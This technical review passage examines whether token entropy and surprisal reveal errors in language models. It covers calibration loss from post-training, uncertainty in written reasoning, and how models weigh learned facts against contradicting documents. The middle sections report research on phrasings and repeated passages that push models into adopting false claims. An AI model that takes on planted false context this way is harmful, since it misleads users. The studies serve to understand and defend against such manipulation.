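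With Llama 3 8B, surprisal and entropy each had an AUROC of 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced missed errors and false alarms, entropy caught 86% of the false units, but only 17% of the units it flagged were false. These figures imply that it flagged about three quarters of all units. If it had flagged units at random, 15% of them would have been false. Changing the model made less difference than changing the uncertainty score.

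The best score, called Focus, reached an AUROC of 0.78, and 38% of its flags were correct. It counts only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens to the later ones that draw on them. This helps because an early mistake can raise the probability the model gives to later ones. For example, once a biography has the wrong profession, a matching employer is easy to predict. False content also becomes more common as a sentence goes on, rising from 9% of the first six words to 36% of the last six.

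None of the 17 models wrote the biographies. A true statement can therefore have a high surprisal just because Llama would have worded it differently or has less information about the person than ChatGPT does. The result shows that token probabilities are a poor way for one model to check another's text. A model scoring its own text might do better or worse, since its errors are mostly tokens to which it assigned a high probability.

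### Confident errors

If a model has firmly learned a false fact, it gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and both entropy and sampling miss the error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to find such errors by asking other models the same question. They compute two averages:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

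total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

Subtracting a model's self-disagreement from its total uncertainty leaves the disagreement that appears only when its answers are compared with those of other models. For example, if a model names the same wrong city ten times while four other models name different cities, its self-disagreement is near zero but its total uncertainty is high.

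Hamidieh and colleagues pooled ten datasets and found that, even among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers differed significantly more from other models' answers than correct ones did. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using total uncertainty instead of self-disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hamidieh and colleagues define confidence as agreement between samples, but they also compared their method with token entropy and top-token probability. When they tested Mistral 7B, total uncertainty averaged 0.72 across the datasets, and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.64. The method fails when models share a misconception, and it raises false alarms on tasks with many good answers, such as summarizing an article.

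Invented references are a harder case because entropy can be misleading. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, put 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half had verifiable answers, and half invited the model to make something up, for example about a fictional disease. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 overall, but when asked for citations, the models produced fake references with lower entropy than real ones. According to Mason and Anand, a plausible author and year are easy to generate, while a real reference requires specific details that the model may only half remember. They don't report a separate AUROC for this reversal, so its size is unclear.

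They also measured how much entropy helps someone who can check only some of the answers. With no checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Checking the 30% with the highest entropy raised this to 90.2%, while checking the longest 30% raised it to 87.6%. Entropy is thus useful for deciding what to check, but only 2.6 points better than length. Looking up whether cited sources exist, and using entropy for everything else, gave 91.8%.

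### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Measurements taken before and after post-training don't support Mason and Anand's claim that standard training can't change entropy without also changing how often the model is right, which is their reason for arguing that entropy is hard to fake. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 lost calibration at this stage, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the loss as a general pattern that can occur even as accuracy improves.

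Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro with four options per question. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt they used for the base model and once in the chat format that assistants normally use. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

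| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Their expected calibration error (ECE) covers the probabilities of all four options, not only the chosen one. Post-training tripled ECE while accuracy rose by less than four points. The increase in ECE varied widely between models, from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B in the chat format and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

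The chat format also affects token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer, either in the user's message or in the assistant's reply, and asked whether it was correct. On average, the models gave "true" a probability 15.8 percentage points higher when the same answer was in the assistant's reply.

Some kinds of post-training harm calibration more than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning on example responses, and one with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the responses that people preferred. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the loss function. Supervised tuning uses cross-entropy, like the original training, and cross-entropy favors probabilities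 that match how often each token actually occurs in context.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that for a certain type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model gives A a probability of p. The expected cross-entropy is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the expected reward is

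0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which keeps rising until p = 1. The model earns the most by always answering A, and its probability then no longer reflects the 30% chance of being wrong.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that reinforcement learning can make a model more overconfident even as it becomes more accurate. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of the calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but confidence this high for long solutions suggests that they averaged over the length.

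They also claim to prove that such training, unless something preserves entropy, ends with all the probability on a single correct response. The proof shows only that this is one of the best outcomes, since dividing the probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. It does follow that the reward doesn't encourage keeping any probability on alternatives, whether or not there are grounds for doubt. Their remedy is to train the model to write a confidence figure after its solution, with a separate reward for getting that figure right. This can give users a better number, but it doesn't fix the solution's token probabilities.

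Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful for ranking answers, as Gabriel and Wang's AUROC of 0.82 with instruction-tuned models shows. But a threshold such as "reject answers below 0.8" no longer corresponds to rejecting answers with less than an 80% chance of being correct.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning above it. After the words "so the total is 102, and the answer is", the token "102" is almost certain, even if an earlier step was a guess. In terms of probabilities, with r standing for a possible line of reasoning:

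P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

A model might reason its way to answer A in 60% of runs and to answer B in 40%, and give the answer it reaches a probability of 0.99 each time. Its overall probability for A is then only about 0.6. The final token's probability doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it depends on which reasoning the model happened to write in that run.

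*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows the effect in models that answer questions about images. A model reasoned and answered several times in one conversation, with all its earlier replies still in the prompt. After just one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1, but its accuracy had not improved. The effect also grows within a single solution. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of confidence scores from token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth.

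Small differences in uncertainty between near-certain answers can still help predict errors. In one test in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025), entropy over the answer tokens had a very poor ECE of 0.47 but a good AUROC of 0.82. Averaging entropy over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.36, which is worse than chance.

It is less clear whether uncertainty during the reasoning predicts errors. *ERR+* (2026) found that token entropy falls more sharply in correct solutions to mathematics problems than in wrong ones. *Think Just Enough* (2025) found no significant difference for Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. *Entropy trajectory shape* instead measured uncertainty about the final answer after each step. The total drop in this uncertainty had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06), but whether it fell steadily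 did predict correctness. Keeping only the solutions with a steady fall raised accuracy by 5.8 points while covering 73.7% of the questions.

Token scores appear to predict errors in long solutions partly because they reflect length. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) reports results for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. Average surprisal per token had AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.33, so wrong solutions tended to look more certain than correct ones. Summed surprisal had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.79. The sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the improvement must come from wrong solutions being longer. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a method that discards solutions with low token confidence. A token score therefore needs to predict errors better than length does,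 since tokens can be counted without access to their probabilities.

Entropy predicts accuracy more reliably for groups of answers than for single answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a small classifier on entropy statistics from one easy and one hard benchmark, then used it to estimate accuracy on eight others. The average error ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points across nine models. The classifier's mistakes on individual answers largely cancel out over a benchmark. A developer could therefore learn that a model does badly on a type of question without learning which answers are wrong.

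### Access to token probabilities

Users of commercial models can compute these scores only if the provider returns token probabilities. Mason and Anand report that early interfaces, such as the one for GPT-3, returned them, but that the newest and most capable models typically return only text. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, however, write that most services still provide log-probabilities, for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Both claims can be true if the services that provide log-probabilities mostly run open or older models. Mason and Anand obtained the top five log-probabilities for open models of up to 671 billion parameters through Together.ai, a hosting company, and entropy still predicted errors, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88.

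The 20 most probable tokens are usually enough to estimate entropy, since Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found little difference between entropy over the top 20 tokens and entropy over the full vocabulary. Using only the top five can be misleading. If a model spreads probability evenly over twenty names, the top five contribute only 1.1 of the 4.3 bits of entropy. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, so the two cases could look alike. Where an interface returns only text, users can still compare several sampled answers, as Hamidieh and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

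## How a learned prior and a contradicting context combine

When a document contradicts what a model learned, both the document and the learned knowledge affect the entropy of the model's answer, and their effects can cancel out. This makes entropy hard to interpret, as a small calculation shows.

### An illustration with two answers

In a simplified case, a question has only two possible answers, the one the model gives from memory and the one in the document. The odds of the document's answer are its probability divided by the probability of the remembered answer. If each answer is a single token, the natural logarithm of these odds is the logit of the document's answer minus the logit of the remembered answer.

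Without the document, the log-odds are −b, where b stands for the strength of the learned prior. A prior of 0.95 gives b = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.9. The document raises the log-odds by a, which gives:

log-odds = a − b

P(document's answer) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(b − a)]

Bayes' theorem has the same form if a is the logarithm of how much more likely such a document would be if its answer were true. A language model need not follow Bayes' theorem, so a here covers anything in the prompt that favors the document's answer, including the wording of the instructions. The table keeps the prior fixed at b = 6 and makes the context stronger from row to row:

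| Context (a) | a − b | Probability of the document's answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.025 bits |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 8 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 bits |
| 12 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.025 bits |

In the first row, the context has no effect and there is no conflict. In the last, the context completely overrides a strong prior, yet the entropy is the same. Entropy measures how evenly matched the two sources are, so it can't distinguish a severe conflict in which one source dominates from no conflict. High entropy doesn't prove that a conflict is severe either, since a weak prior and an equally weak context (a = b = 0.5) also give 1 bit.

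Comparing the entropy with and without the document only partly helps to detect a conflict. In this model, the document raises entropy when a is between 0 and 2b, and lowers it when a is greater than 2b. When a equals 2b, the two answers swap probabilities and the entropy stays the same. With a prior of 0.95, for example, the language model goes from 95% certain of one answer to 95% certain of the other, and the entropy is 0.29 bits both times.

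The formula also assumes that the document does not change b, which is doubtful because even irrelevant text can weaken a learned answer. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier experiments on six models in which an added passage displaced the trained answer in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant.

### Prior probability and distance from the truth

The *ClashEval* experiments of 2024 tested both parts of the formula. Wu and colleagues recorded the probability of each closed-book answer, which corresponds to b, and altered the documents by graded amounts, which should change a. They used about 1,300 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The table covers the cases in which the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong:

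| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the wrong one | Gave a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

Newer models have replaced all six, so the rates are of historical interest. When only the document was right, the same models adopted its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. They followed correct documents more often than incorrect ones, but this doesn't show that they could distinguish correct documents from incorrect ones. The difference could also arise because a model that answers wrongly from memory usually has a weaker prior, and because many of the incorrect documents contained absurd values.

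Adoption fell as the probability of the closed-book answer rose, in all six subject areas and in all three models that returned token probabilities. The slope of the fitted line ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At a slope of −0.45, adoption was 4.5 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in the probability of the closed-book answer.

The method may understate this effect, which looks modest. Wu and colleagues sorted the answers by probability into ten bins of equal width, so the top bin, from 0.9 to 1.0, contains every prior with b above 2.2. If a is 3, the two-answer model predicts a probability for the document's answer of 0.99 when the prior is 0.1, 0.69 when it is 0.9, and 0.17 when it is 0.99. Most of this drop happens inside the top bin, so a straight line through ten points can't capture it.

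Models also adopted the document's value less often the further it was from their own answer, which fits a smaller *a* for less plausible claims. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus followed incorrect documents 30% less than GPT-4o at equal distances.

The model's prior and the document are not enough to explain the third answers, which match neither. GPT-4o dated Frank Thompson Jr.'s appointment as chairman of a congressional committee to 1975, but answered 1977 when shown a document that gave 1987. In another case, it named Kharkiv as the birthplace of an Ivan Rybovalov, who was born in Simferopol. When shown a document in which the city had been changed to the joke name "Simpsonsopolis", it answered "Simferopol". The distorted name, or something else in the document, apparently led the model to the real one.

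Two further tests changed a document's influence without changing its claim. When prompted to use its "reasonable judgment", GPT-4 adopted the claim less often than when prompted to follow the document strictly, and its adoption depended more on the prior. Adding four related documents cut GPT-4o's adoption of wrong answers from 58% to 38% and Claude Opus's adoption of right answers from 90% to 78%. The extra text therefore seems to weaken a document's influence whether or not the document is correct.

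Wu and colleagues then used token probabilities to choose between the two answers. They kept the closed-book answer if its average token probability was higher than that of the answer given with the document. On cases where at least one source was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Accuracy rose to 75.4% when they instead ranked each probability among those for the same type of answer, closed-book or with a document, and compared the ranks. The rate at which GPT-4o kept a wrong answer despite a correct document quadrupled. However, replacing answers at random until that rate was equally high gave an accuracy of only 57.5%.

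The ranks were necessary because probabilities with a document were distributed very differently from closed-book probabilities, which were spread almost evenly from low to high. Probabilities with a document must have been bunched near the top, since switching to ranks made the rule choose the closed-book answer more often. The two-answer model predicts this bunching when a is usually much larger than b.

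### Popular facts and explicit instructions

Jeripity Venkata estimated the prior from public statistics instead of closed-book probabilities, and distinguished a learned fact's strength from its uniqueness. Strength is how often the fact appeared in the training data, which he estimated from the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Uniqueness is how consistent the training data was about the fact, which he estimated from how rarely people had edited the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

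The two properties were uncorrelated in his sample of 450 PopQA questions (r = −0.002), and only strength predicted whether a model resisted a false sentence. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of adopting the sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Like the two-answer model, the regression behind these figures treats the log-odds of adoption as a sum of separate effects.

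The first two columns of figures below show how often each model adopted the false sentence after it had already given its own answer in an earlier turn. The last two come from a separate test on 100 questions, in which only the instruction changed:

| Model | Least-viewed third | Most-viewed third | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 72% | 100% | 8% |
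| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 54% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 43% | 100% | 71% |

When the false sentence preceded the question, with no earlier answer, popularity had almost no effect. Four of the five models adopted the sentence in at least 94% of cases in every group. This result doesn't mean that the models had learned all the facts equally well, because differences in b barely change the outcome if a is far larger than b for every question.

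Page views are also a rough guide to what a model knows. The five models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly without a document, and many of their wrong answers must have been guesses. In a version of the test that repeated the model's earlier answer, Llama adopted the false sentence in 83% of cases where that answer was wrong and in 57% where it was right. For the other models, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

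The instruction had a far greater effect than popularity. Changing it reduced GPT-5.5's adoption of the false claims from 100% to 6% with the same questions and false sentences. The instruction to use its own knowledge also warned that the document "may contain errors", so the test doesn't separate the effect of specifying a source from the effect of the warning. Jeripity Venkata did not measure token probabilities, but in the two-answer model both extremes would produce low entropy, so a developer could reverse the outcome of a conflict by editing the prompt and see almost no change in the uncertainty score.

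### Plausible passages and repeated passages

Instructions were much less effective in experiments by Sun and colleagues, who used whole passages instead of single sentences. When asked to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly.

This seems to conflict with the 6% adoption rate for GPT-5.5, but the tests differed in several ways besides the model. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from datasets where questions have two or more acceptable answers, each with a supporting text. Jeripity Venkata drew a random entity of the right type, which sometimes produced nonsense, such as an Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul. The value of a should be much larger for a well-supported alternative than for a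 bare sentence, and the same instruction may not be enough to cancel it.

The opposite instruction did not fully work either. When Sun and colleagues told models to rely only on the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its learned prior. GPT-5.2 lost the most, about 31 points with an implausible passage. Conflict made little difference only when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, which does not require judging whether the sentence is true.

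They also tested whether giving reasons makes a contradiction more effective. They added an explanation to some passages and, to control for length, repeated others until they were equally long. In one task, the model saw passages supporting two different answers and had to report both. Of its errors, 23.1% gave only the contradicting answer with the plain passage, 23.2% with the explanation and 48.1% with the repetition. Repeating a claim adds no evidence for it, so *a* does not measure the quality of the evidence.

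The phrasing of a contradicting sentence also affects how much it influences a model. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel et al., 2026) tested 3,462 false claims, each phrased in 19 ways, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It kept only facts that a model had answered correctly without the claim, so every claim contradicted the model's learned answer. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority and sentences written as if for a child were among the most effective forms, while counterfactuals, weak claims ("might be") and reports of someone's belief were among the least effective.

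Suppositions such as "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked high, though a model that answers "London" may just be accepting the premise. Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families followed the false claims less often, while the instruction-tuned Qwen models followed them often at almost every size. A larger model may have a stronger prior, but the experiment doesn't show whether size changes a, b or both.

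Augenstein reports that models also reject the context less often when it comes from real searches than when it is artificial. In her group's study of real documents, models drew more on text from fact-checking sites, possibly because it is direct and assertive, and less on long documents.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Adoption rates count only changes in the final answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a score that covers the whole probability distribution. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

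ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × ln [p(a | c, q) ÷ p(a | q)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, and it is 0 if the context changes nothing.

The persuasion score detects a change that entropy misses. In the earlier example, a model went from 95% certain of one answer to 95% certain of the other, so its entropy did not change. With the closed-book distribution as the baseline p(a | q), the score is 0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19, or 2.65 nats.

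A question's susceptibility score is its average persuasion score over many contexts. It equals a difference between two entropies:

χ(q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

The second term is the average entropy of the model's answers when it is given a context. The equation holds only if the first term is the entropy of the model's answers pooled over all the contexts, which can differ greatly from its closed-book entropy. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) describes susceptibility more loosely as the average change when a context is added.

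If an experimenter uses two contexts equally often, and each makes the model completely certain of a different answer, the entropy is zero with either context. But the pooled answers are split evenly, so susceptibility is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two answers.

Du and colleagues computed both scores for Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They covered 122 topics, such as capitals and official languages, with 100 entities each. Half of the entities were real, and half were invented so that the model couldn't have learned anything about them. Sampling whole answers would have taken a lot of compute, so they used the distribution of the next token. The scores therefore miss differences between answers that share their first token.

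In nearly all topics, contexts that mentioned the entity had higher persuasion scores than contexts that didn't. In the model studied most closely, entities that appeared more often in the training data had lower susceptibility scores. Both results fit the idea that a model's prior gets stronger with exposure. But a high susceptibility score alone doesn't show whether the context overturned a belief or filled a gap in the model's knowledge.

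A context that leads a model to give the context's answer should also have a higher persuasion score than one that doesn't. Successful contexts scored significantly higher in 59% of topics for open questions, but in only 34% for yes/no questions. One possible reason is that the score doesn't distinguish which answer the model moves toward. If a model is evenly split between yes and no, a context that moves it to 95% for one answer scores 0.49 nats, whether or not the context supports that answer.

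*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) added a measure of whether the context moves the model toward or away from a chosen target answer. Its targeted persuasion score is the distance between the model's answer distribution and the target without the context, minus the same distance with the context. In the simplest version, the score is the change in the target's probability, which is 0.90 in the example where the two answers swap. Other versions give partial credit for near misses, so a film rating of 4 counts as closer to 5 than a rating of 2 does.

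In a test of the simple version on 500 questions about official languages, using Qwen2.5 7B, some contexts greatly raised the probability of the answer they supported without making it the most likely one. In a separate test, contradictory information had more influence at the start or end of a long context than in the middle, although the final answers did not show this. Entropy can rise when the effect is partial like this, because a − b moves closer to zero without changing sign.

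### Facts on which the training data disagree

In the cases so far, the prior has favored one answer, but a model may divide its probability among several if its training data contain different versions of a fact. Such a model might accept a document's answer more readily, and high closed-book entropy, measured before the model sees any document, might identify the questions where this happens.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DYNAMICQA* with three kinds of facts. Static facts had no recorded changes in Wikidata, temporal facts had more than one, and disputable facts came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back. They used about 2,500 questions each for static and temporal facts, and 694 for disputable facts. Each static or temporal question came with a real Wikipedia passage and a copy in which a similar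 entity replaced the answer. Each disputable question came with two passages, one for each side of the dispute.

The researchers called a model persuaded if it gave the passage's answer only after seeing the passage:

| Facts | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78% | 71% | 61% |
| Temporal | 61% | 52% | 45% |
| Disputable | 64% | 63% | 60% |

Contrary to that expectation, static facts were the easiest to override. But most "persuaded" cases probably didn't involve a passage contradicting a strong prior. Often the passage just supplied an answer the model couldn't give without it. The models answered at most 13% of the static questions and 10% of the temporal ones correctly without a passage, and half of the passages were unaltered.

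Marjanović and colleagues then examined what predicted persuasion by context. They measured persuasion with a version of Du and colleagues' score that compares groups of sampled answers instead of first tokens. For Llama 2 on temporal facts, closed-book semantic entropy did not correlate with persuasion (r = 0.003). Facts that had changed more often were harder to update (r = −0.27 for the number of edits), and popularity had a weak positive correlation with persuasion (r = 0.10). The number of edits explained only about 7% of the variation, and a regression with all the predictors explained 14%.

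Semantic entropy may have failed partly because of how *DYNAMICQA* computed it. Under the standard definition, ten samples can form at most ten groups, which limits semantic entropy to 3.3 bits, but the paper's averages run from about 10 to 19. Its formula takes the plain average of the groups' surprisals instead of weighting them by probability, and each surprisal grows with the length of the answer. The score therefore mixes disagreement about the fact with differences in length and wording.

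But even a perfect measure of entropy might not predict whether a document will change a model's answer, because entropy doesn't depend on which answers share the probability. Suppose one model gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 to two old versions of a fact and 0.01 to the document's answer. A second model gives 0.95 to its own answer and 0.05 to the document's. The first model's entropy is 1.07 bits, and the second's is 0.29. If the document multiplies the odds of its answer by 30, the probability of that answer rises to 0.23 in the first model and 0.61 in the second, so only the second model changes its answer, even though it was more certain.

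The surprisal of the document's answer, measured without the document, captures this difference. It is 6.6 bits for the first model in the example and 4.3 for the second. Marjanović and colleagues measured the average surprisal per token in the same way and found it significantly higher for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones. This fits the lower persuasion rates and suggests that the models' uncertainty about changing facts did not raise the probability of the particular answer in the passage.

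The finding about edits conflicts with Jeripity Venkata's result that uniqueness predicted nothing, but the two studies counted edits differently. Marjanović and colleagues counted changes to one property of a subject, such as who holds an office, while Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to the subject's entry, including those to unrelated properties. His questions were also mostly about the directors, authors and genres of creative works, which rarely change.

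## How entropy and surprisal change when a context is added

A single entropy value is hard to interpret because entropy varies so much between questions even before a context is added. To remove much of this variation, one can compute the entropy of the model's next-token distribution for the question alone and again with the context in the prompt, then subtract the first value from the second. The model and the question stay the same, so the difference must come from the context. This comparison is the best case for using token-level uncertainty as a sign of conflict, and two methods for detecting conflicts while a model writes its answer start from it.

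### The entropy-band argument

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents COIECD, a method that works at the decoding step, where a system picks the next token from the model's probabilities.

Earlier researchers hypothesized that a model's average entropy stays within a narrow, nearly flat band as it writes natural-sounding text. Yuan and colleagues add the assumption that if a context agrees with what the model learned, the model could have written that context itself. Reading it should then be like continuing the model's own text, so entropy should stay inside the band.

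Let H₀ be the token entropy without the context and H_c the entropy with it. If the band has a width of β and both values lie inside it, they can't be further apart than its width:

|H_c − H₀| < β

This limits the entropy shift, but the shift belongs to a position in the text, and a decoding method has to decide about individual tokens. A second hypothesis covers these: each word in natural text has a surprisal close to the entropy at its position, so it is about as surprising as the model expected the next word to be. If I(y) is the surprisal of token y with the context in place, and it lies within ε of H_c, the two limits add up:

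|I(y) − H₀| < β + ε

A token outside this limit is a suspected conflict. Its surprisal may be far below the closed-book entropy or far above it.

The weak step is the assumption that how easily a model can write a passage shows whether the passage contradicts what it knows. A model might be unable to write a passage simply because it never learned the facts in it. It might also easily write a common misconception that contradicts its usual answer.

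### From the limit to a flag

COIECD doesn't set values for β and ε. It calculates I(y) − H₀ for every token in the vocabulary and converts the results into a distribution with a softmax:

p_δ(y) = softmax[I(y) − H₀]

The method then flags tokens whose p_δ is close to the lowest or highest value in the vocabulary (within a factor of four at the recommended setting). It flags tokens at the low end only if at least two qualify, and treats a single one as a confident answer with no conflict.

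The softmax has an unintended effect here. Adding a constant to every input leaves its output unchanged, and H₀ is the same for every token at a given position, so the closed-book entropy cancels. What remains is exp[I(y)], which equals 1 ÷ p_c(y), where p_c is the token's probability with the context. The lowest p_δ therefore belongs to the most probable token, and the condition at the low end becomes:

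p_c(y) > ¼ × (probability of the top token), for at least two tokens

As printed, the formulas for the flag test whether the second most probable token has more than a quarter of the top token's probability once the context is added. They don't compare the model's predictions with and without the context. At the high end, the flag catches only tokens that are nearly as improbable as the least probable one in the vocabulary, and the model would hardly ever output those.

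Yuan and colleagues removed each of COIECD's two flags in turn and tested the method on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with passages from Wikipedia. Llama 2 13B, sampling from its most probable tokens, matched the reference answer exactly in 43.8% of cases with ordinary decoding and 46.2% with COIECD. The exact-match rate was 46.1% without the high-end flag and 44.1% without the low-end flag (the quarter rule), so almost all of the benefit comes from the quarter rule.

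The closed-book probabilities do matter once the method acts on a flag. At the recommended setting, unflagged tokens keep their probability p_c(y), while flagged ones get a new score:

p_c(y)² ÷ p₀(y)

where p₀ is the closed-book probability. This favors tokens that the context has made more likely.

In the president example, with invented probabilities and no other candidates, the model gives Biden 0.95 and Trump 0.05 without the retrieved page. With the page, it gives Biden 0.45 and Trump 0.55. The method flags both names because both now exceed a quarter of the leading probability, or 0.14. Biden's score is 0.45² ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, and Trump's is 0.55² ÷ 0.05, or 6.05. After rescaling, Trump's probability is 0.97.

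If the page had raised Trump's probability to 0.95, Biden's 0.05 would have missed the threshold and COIECD would have flagged nothing, although the page contradicts the model's memory just as much. If the probabilities had been 0.45 and 0.55 both with and without the page, COIECD would have flagged both names although the page had no effect. This false alarm is harmless because the new score equals the old probability when p₀ and p_c are the same.

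That may be why COIECD lowers accuracy only slightly on questions the model could already answer. Context-aware decoding (CAD), the main competing method, applies the same kind of correction to every token. On questions that Llama 2 13B had answered correctly without a passage, CAD lowered the exact-match rate from 73.1% to 67.5%, while COIECD lowered it only to 72.4%. On the other questions, CAD raised the rate from 38.5% to 40.5%, and COIECD raised it to 39.9%.

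Yuan and colleagues also checked the underlying assumption. They had Llama 2 13B answer 500 questions labelled as conflicting and 500 labelled as non-conflicting, and measured how much its entropy varied within each answer. The variation was generally larger in the conflicting group, which split into two clusters, one with a large spread. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the check measured variation within an answer instead of the shift between two prompts. In addition, the label "conflicting" means only that the model's closed-book answer was wrong, so the check mostly compares facts the model knew with facts it didn't know. The label applied to 77% of Natural Questions for Llama 2 13B and to 99% for OPT 6.7B, an older model that the researchers describe as having little factual knowledge.

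### CK-PLUG and the sign of the entropy shift

A method called CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), tests the entropy shift directly. At each position in the answer, it computes one distribution from the full prompt and another from the question and the answer so far, without the retrieved text. The difference is the "confidence gain":

CG = H₀ − H_c

CG is the entropy shift with its sign reversed, so a negative CG means the context has raised entropy. The method treats positions with negative CG as potential conflicts.

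The supporting evidence comes from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on Natural Questions. Entropy was measured where each model output the key words of its answer. Passages that supported the correct answer lowered entropy sharply, while passages with a swapped answer raised it, though less clearly in two of the four comparisons. The algorithm that located the key words was given both the correct and the swapped answer. A deployed system doesn't have these answers, so it must test every token, including those that only affect the wording.

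For a flagged position, CK-PLUG gives each candidate token the score

α log p₀ + (1 − α) log(p_c ÷ p₀)

and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. It considers only tokens near the top of either part's ranking. The user sets α. At 1, only the closed-book distribution counts, and at 0, only the change that the context caused. The expression is easier to read when rearranged:

(1 − α) log p_c + (2α − 1) log p₀

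At α = 0.5, the second term vanishes, so the candidates are ranked as in ordinary decoding. This explains why the results at this setting almost match the baseline. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, they match to the last decimal. This agreement follows from the algebra, although *Parameters vs. Context* presents it as evidence of a good balance between the two sources.

CK-PLUG can also choose α automatically:

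α = H_c ÷ (H₀ + H_c)

The method is meant to rely more on memory when the context leaves the model uncertain. But it intervenes only when H_c is larger than H₀, so α is always above 0.5 and the automatic version can only push the answer towards memory.

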